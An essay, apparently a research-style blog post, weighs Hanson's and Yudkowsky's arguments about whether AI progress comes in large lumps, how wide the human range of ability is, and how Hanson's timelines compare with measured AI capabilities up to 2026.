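Machine learning could have the same citation curve as other fields and still be lumpy enough for foom. *Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the word, raises the objection that power laws are themselves lumpy, so foom might need only the ordinary amount of lumpiness. Hanson told AI Impacts that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, but this is not true of every group of papers. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) found that the top 1% of articles by fifteen Nobel laureates had 30% of the citations, and the top 10% had 71%. Inventions may be just as unequal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Breakthroughs and the 'Long Tail' of Innovation* describes almost all of them as useless, a few as moderately valuable and a very few as breakthroughs.

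A power law can describe progress that comes mostly in small steps or mostly in a few large ones, depending on its exponent. If the value of innovations follows a simple power law with exponent *a* (greater than 1), the most valuable fraction *p* of them supplies *p*^(1 − 1/*a*) of the total value. If *a* is 2, the top 1% of innovations supply 10% of the value, which fits Hanson's view. If *a* is 1.16, they supply 53%, and a team that found one of them early could be far ahead. Hanson's argument therefore depends on a fairly high exponent, which he would have to measure for AI in particular.

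### What made language models more efficient

Language models allow a more direct measurement than citations do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much less computing power developers needed to train an equally good model in 2023 than in 2012, and which changes in method were responsible. They removed features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra computing power it then needed. They also trained transformers of several sizes, did the same with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, and extrapolated the difference between the two to 2023 training budgets.

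Most of the individual features saved less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. In small models, multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would give a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. If that is typical, a team with ten secret 1% steps may be less than 10% ahead.

The result was very different at the scale of 2023. The savings multiply, so the table compares them by how many doublings of efficiency each provides.

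| Change | Saving in computing power | Doublings | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress, which is much lumpier than Hanson's view of innovation suggests. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (learned numbers). It also stops in 2023 and leaves out improvements in training data. An earlier study put the total gain at 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Even if small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large changes would still account for a little over 70% of the progress. Hanson's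 best reply may be that the transformer was several steps in one, because it combined older ideas such as attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input.

The transformer's advantage also grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and reached 352-fold only because developers later spent far more on computing. Steadily rising budgets can thus make one old discovery look like continuous progress in algorithms, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence for many small innovations than Hanson supposed.

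The same finding makes it less likely that a small team in a basement could pull far ahead. A discovery of this kind does little for anyone who cannot afford large training runs, and its value may not show in small experiments. Google's researchers, who had the computers, published the transformer, and other companies built on it. In 2022 Hanson observed that machine-learning systems seemed relatively close to one another in ability, and several companies still compete for the lead in late 2026. Small gaps between laboratories are good evidence that discoveries spread but poor evidence that the discoveries are small, because a large discovery also leaves small gaps if everyone can read about it.

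### Thresholds

Small steps can add up to a sudden jump. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of the atomic bomb, which combined many improvements. None of them produced any explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. Yudkowsky made a similar point at Jane Street when he said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

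Hanson cannot rule out a large step in principle, since he accepts a threshold for brain emulations and explains the success of early humans by another. On his account, modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements brought our ancestors to the point where culture could accumulate. But he thinks most technologies are useful before they are finished. Language models fit that description, since people used early ones that made frequent mistakes. An atomic bomb does not, because it is useless when only 90% complete.

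Particular abilities can still appear quite suddenly. Suppose an agent has to get a hundred steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. The first team to make the last few improvements would have a much more useful product than its rivals, but not necessarily for long. If the field makes one small improvement a day, a team that is ten improvements ahead reaches that reliability ten days before its rivals.

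### Improvements that speed up improvement

In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson answered a version of the argument that ten days could be enough if the system used them to improve itself. He wrote that better software does make it easier to write still better software, but that this gives one project an advantage only if the effect is much stronger inside the project than outside it.

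A simple model shows what they disagree about. Team A starts 10% ahead of team B. If both grow at the same percentage rate, A stays 10% ahead. Suppose instead that each team's percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*². A's ability then approaches infinity as B approaches only eleven times its starting level. No real system would grow without limit, and B could copy some of A's work. But under this assumption, a small lead becomes a huge one without either team making a large discovery.

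One likely limit is computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough computing power to use them. It concludes that in this case even a leap in algorithms from automated research would not raise ability until more chips were available. A project that began with few chips would have to buy or steal more before it could pull away from its rivals.

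Hanson's own reading of history partly supports the view that gains in intelligence could be lumpy. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he distinguished innovation from meta-innovation, which changes how fast innovations accumulate. He considers innovation smooth on the largest scales but meta-innovation "very lumpy". Nearly all of it came in four events: the beginnings of natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Each of the last three multiplied the growth rate by sixty or more, and each of the four was probably set off by one final key change. An AI that greatly speeds up research would be a natural candidate for the fifth.

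He still does not expect it to favour one small project, because he thinks all four events improved the spread of innovations more than their creation. A faster way to spread ideas helps everyone who can receive them. This fits farming and industry fairly well, since people elsewhere could copy both, but it fits human culture less well, because other primates could not copy it and fell far behind.

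At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's answer assumes each project does only a small part of all the thinking that goes into AI. If so, a small lead stays small, because most of what a project uses comes from others. This assumption was plainly true when people did all the research. It becomes less certain as AI takes over more of the work, because a laboratory with better models and more chips than its rivals can do a larger share of the world's AI research.

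## How wide the human range is, and how much work lies above it

A laboratory that does most of the world's AI research benefits more from that position if a lot of progress is still possible. The distance between human level and superintelligence also matters, because a short distance would leave rivals little time to catch up. Hanson has written little about this distance. People infer much of what they attribute to him about the human range from his view that ability comes mostly from content.

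### What Hanson has said about the range

His most direct statement is a blog post about how badly many people do at simple tasks. Hanson (2009), in *Stupider Than You Realize*, wrote that clever people tend to overestimate how clever everyone else is. He had noticed this himself when he moved from top universities, where he was a student, to a middling one, where he taught. As evidence he gave results from a 1992 literacy survey of American adults:

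- 93% could find the expiry date on a driving licence.
- 74% could tick the "Please Call" box on a message slip after reading that the caller wanted a call back.
- 52% could use a table in an almanac to say whether US oil exports rose or fell between 1976 and 1978.
- 16% could explain the purpose of a trade show after reading a short newspaper article about it.
- 11% could write a brief paragraph on how far parents and teachers agreed, using a table of their answers.

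Hanson thinks the range of human performance is wider than it looks to people at the top. The post is not about machines. A literacy test measures natural ability but also schooling and practice, which are content in his sense, so the results fit his broader view.

In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a genetic reason why people share a brain design. Suppose complex brain machinery needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution could hardly favour the complete machinery. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece, with each piece spreading to nearly everyone before the next can depend on it.

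Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that careers exaggerate the differences between minds. He wrote that if a virus killed most of the cleverest people, the next generation would still have physicists, because universities would train the cleverest of those who were left. Some of those physicists would have managed a McDonald's in our world. This supports his claim that the human range is narrow, but it also implies that training plays a large part in making a physicist, which is closer to Hanson's position.

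### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have a huge effect is the difference between chimpanzees and people. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built major new machinery in the brain. Both species have almost the same brain areas. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times. Yet chimpanzees do no science and have almost no part in the economy. They know some things that we do not, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but this experience does not put them ahead in any field of research.

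He also saw no sign that brains had become harder to improve. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook, evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later step should have taken much longer. Yudkowsky admitted that the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains was only suggestive evidence about AI.

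Hanson agreed that something had happened to humans, but doubted it was mainly a gain in raw ability. He thought chimpanzees could do many jobs in our society if they were willing to take instructions, and that their social skills might be further behind ours than their thinking. He also thought people had probably had language for about a million years, and had become vastly more powerful over that time by accumulating culture. A change in the brain may have made culture possible, but foom would need a series of changes that powerful. "How many more of those are there?" he asked. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he saw no clear difference in architecture behind even this change.

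Tests of young children give Hanson some support. Three-year-olds do no better than chimpanzees of the same age on most kinds of mental test, and clearly beat them only at learning from others. Adults beat chimpanzees on many more tests, but they differ from three-year-olds in having both years of instruction and fully developed brains, so the tests cannot show how much of the adult advantage comes from culture.

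If Yudkowsky is right, another small change in design could produce a jump above human level as large as the one from chimpanzees to people. On Hanson's account, our ancestors crossed a threshold that a species crosses only once, and later gains depend on how fast a society can accumulate content.

That could still be very fast. Yudkowsky pointed out that a laptop's processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A machine that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds and the time since Socrates in less than a day. Hanson answered that other people would have fast machines too, so speed alone would not put one basement project ahead of the rest. This is a good reply about who gets ahead, but the world as a whole would still advance just as quickly. There may also be a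 second threshold of the kind Hanson had in mind. Culture began when people could pass on part of what they had learned, and an AI can copy itself with everything it has learned.

### How long AI took to cross the range in games

AI's progress in games shows how long it has taken to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. *The range of human intelligence* (AI Impacts) and *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace 2015) collect the following cases.

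| Game | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800 (beginners have about 800) | About 40 years |
| Checkers | From a respectable amateur to the second-highest-rated player ever | About 40 years, 1952 to 1994 |
| Go | Most of the range | About 25 years |
| Backgammon | Most of the range | About 20 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (a quiz show) | From the weaker champions to better than the best | 2 to 3 years |

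These times are much longer than Yudkowsky's picture implies. *Jeopardy!* is a partial exception, but the programs started at the level of past winners, and AI Impacts guessed that crossing the full human range would have taken at least a decade. Progress in Go looks slow or fast depending on the starting point. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world.

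Most of the cases are board games, which may be unusual. Grace noted that AI passed people quickly in some easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic. She also gave two reasons a more general AI might cross the range faster than chess programs did. It might improve mainly through better algorithms or more data, while chess programs may have improved mainly through better hardware. It might also gain more from each hardware improvement than they did.

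AI Impacts also looked at differences between people. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. All of these people were already good enough to work in a laboratory or enter the competition.

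None of this measures how far ability extends above people, a question AI Impacts deliberately left aside. We also learn little from a wide human range about how hard it is to improve on the best human. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine is hard to improve. Similarly, every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain.

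### Why similar brains might perform so differently

The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw the figures from games. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017), he tried several ways of reconciling those figures with the similarity of human brains.

Harmful mutations explained why people differ, but he thought they left the main puzzle unsolved. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than that between an average person and Einstein.

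Perhaps people use very little of their brains' power when they play chess. Alexander compared this to a girl whose parents have locked her expensive computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a very slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A bad chess player might be doing something similar with a brain that evolved for other purposes, while a master has found a way to use more of it. But this explanation should not apply to driving, which depends on seeing objects and moving around them, as brains evolved to do. Yet self-driving cars had spent years driving better than the worst humans and worse than the best.

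Another possibility was that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance falls in the human range. Alexander agreed that this happens, but was surprised that the average lands there so often. One of his readers suggested that people hold contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance of winning, and so don't hold them for tasks like filling in spreadsheets. That would make human-level performance look more common and longer-lasting than it is.

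Finally, the human range might really be enormous. Alexander imagined an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project took five years to reach the chimpanzee and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein, and more than 37 of those years would fall between the village idiot and Einstein. Brain sizes make such a wide range seem a little less absurd. In a sample of 46 men, brain sizes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference is not much smaller than the one between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's.

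Alexander saw both good and bad news in a wide human range. AI would take longer to cross it at a steady pace. But if evolution produced such a range in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared increasing intelligence to building hydrogen bombs, which were very hard to invent but which engineers could then make bigger by adding more hydrogen. AI could therefore still move through a wide range and beyond it quickly, so Hanson's defenders cannot infer slow progress from the width alone.

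### Language models and the village idiot

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded part of the point. After someone wrote that the claim of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein had proved completely wrong, he agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still only about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

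The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had regarded the diagram as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about how AI would develop. Another reader objected that it was meant to show how much room there is above Einstein, and that slow progress below him does not affect this. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had conceded only the point about how long it takes to get from one man to the other, and had not changed his mind about the room above them.

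Some of his defenders blame the delay on how developers train language models. A model that learns by imitating human text quickly reaches roughly the level of the people who wrote it. It then improves slowly because brilliant writing is scarce, even if ordinary and brilliant minds differ little. On this account, an AI that learned in some other way could still go from idiot to Einstein very quickly. But if the account were right, progress should have slowed near human level, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has kept growing at least as fast as before.

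If Yudkowsky is right that AI reached the level of the village idiot in 2024, it took about two years to cross the human range in mathematics. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, on which many other results had depended. Other work is taking longer, since the same models still fail at many jobs that ordinary professionals do well. Two years is far less than AI took to cross the range in chess, but far more than the hours or days that some readers inferred from the diagram.

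### Turning distance into time

The width of the human range depends on what one measures, and it can vary greatly even for a single game. In Grace's figures, chess programs gained 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled. At that rate, covering the 2,000 points between a beginner and the world champion takes 33 to 67 doublings, or about 10 to 20 orders of magnitude more computing power.

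Grace very roughly estimated that each doubling of human brain size would add 300 points. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and its standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average) is about 10%. Doubling a brain is therefore a change of about seven standard deviations in size, which would suggest a change of about two standard deviations in intelligence. By her estimate, seven doublings, a roughly hundredfold increase in size, would cover the same 2,000 points.

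This kind of estimate can also give some idea of the distance above people. A reader of Econlib's post on the debate argued that traits that vary between people, such as the number of neurons, could go far beyond the human limit in a machine. Ten times as many neurons, well outside the human range, would add about 1,000 points on Grace's figures, half the distance from a beginner to the champion. Both arguments depend on bigger brains causing higher intelligence and on the relationship holding far outside the sizes anyone has studied.

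Even a reliable estimate of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would not be enough to predict how long crossing it will take, because that also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose superintelligence needs either a hundred or a hundred million times as much effective compute as human-level AI, which is two or eight factors of ten. If developers gain one factor of ten a year, the smaller gap takes two years and the larger takes eight. If AI does enough of the research to raise the pace to four factors a year, the smaller gap takes six months and the larger takes two years, which is as long as the smaller gap takes at the slower pace.

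The pace may also change along the way. The table starts from one year for the first factor of ten.

| Time for each further factor of ten | Two factors | Eight factors |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 1.5 years | Just under 2 years |
| The same | 2 years | 8 years |
| Twice as long as the one before | 3 years | 255 years |

Quadrupling the distance adds only about six months when progress speeds up this much, but far more time when progress slows down. Which row is closest to the truth depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

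### Hanson's timeline and the record to 2026

In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He first made this estimate in 2012, by taking AI researchers' judgements of how far their fields had come and assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. This method can produce very long forecasts. In an example AI Impacts gives elsewhere, the roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take about two thousand years.

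Hanson knew that researchers who were asked when human-level AI would arrive usually said in forty or fifty years. He distrusted those answers because they changed with the question. In one survey, researchers put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far away as the date when computers could do nearly everything, though Hanson thought the job losses should follow soon after computers reached that point. He believed people become overconfident when they think about the distant future in the abstract. He also compared the excitement over AlphaGo with earlier booms, in which impressive demonstrations had convinced people that human-level AI was near.

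Hanson's view of step size made him more confident that AI would not arrive early. If AI came in a single lump, after two centuries on average, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year, including the next one. If it came through many small steps, the total time would vary by perhaps 10% either way. He thought AI was closer to the second case. By his account, AI systems in 2019 could not yet match even insects at coping with many small problems in a messy environment.

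Progress since then has been much faster than he expected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

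An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects has not necessarily come 41% of the way to human level, because the remaining projects may be much harder. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, and the index leaves out physical work. But if AI had been a century away from human level in 2019 and had advanced at a steady pace, it would have covered only 7% of the remaining distance by now, which is very hard to reconcile with the progress recorded since then.

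The estimate failed partly because Hanson extrapolated a rate from a period when AI systems used far less computing power. He also assumed that each field had to progress separately, but language models improved at translation, programming and mathematics together. Neither mistake shows that the individual improvements were large, since many small ones in quick succession could have produced the same progress.

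By 2023 Hanson had changed his forecast little, if at all. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical blog post, quotes his prediction that the world economy would probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", most likely because of AI. He expected the transition to last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that past growth trends are of little use for predicting an event with a different cause, just as they would not help predict the effects of a very large nuclear bomb. Hanson replied that his critic had offered no other way to estimate the rate. The record of AI capabilities can now be used to estimate how fast AI is approaching human level, though not how fast the whole economy will grow.

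There is much less evidence about how far ability can extend above the human range. METR expresses difficulty in hours of skilled human work, and the Remote Labor Index records only whether an agent did at least as well as a professional. A model slightly better than the best people and one vastly better could both get a perfect score on the index. Proofs of problems that people had failed to solve show ability beyond the human range, but only in mathematics, and they don't show how much further it is possible to go.
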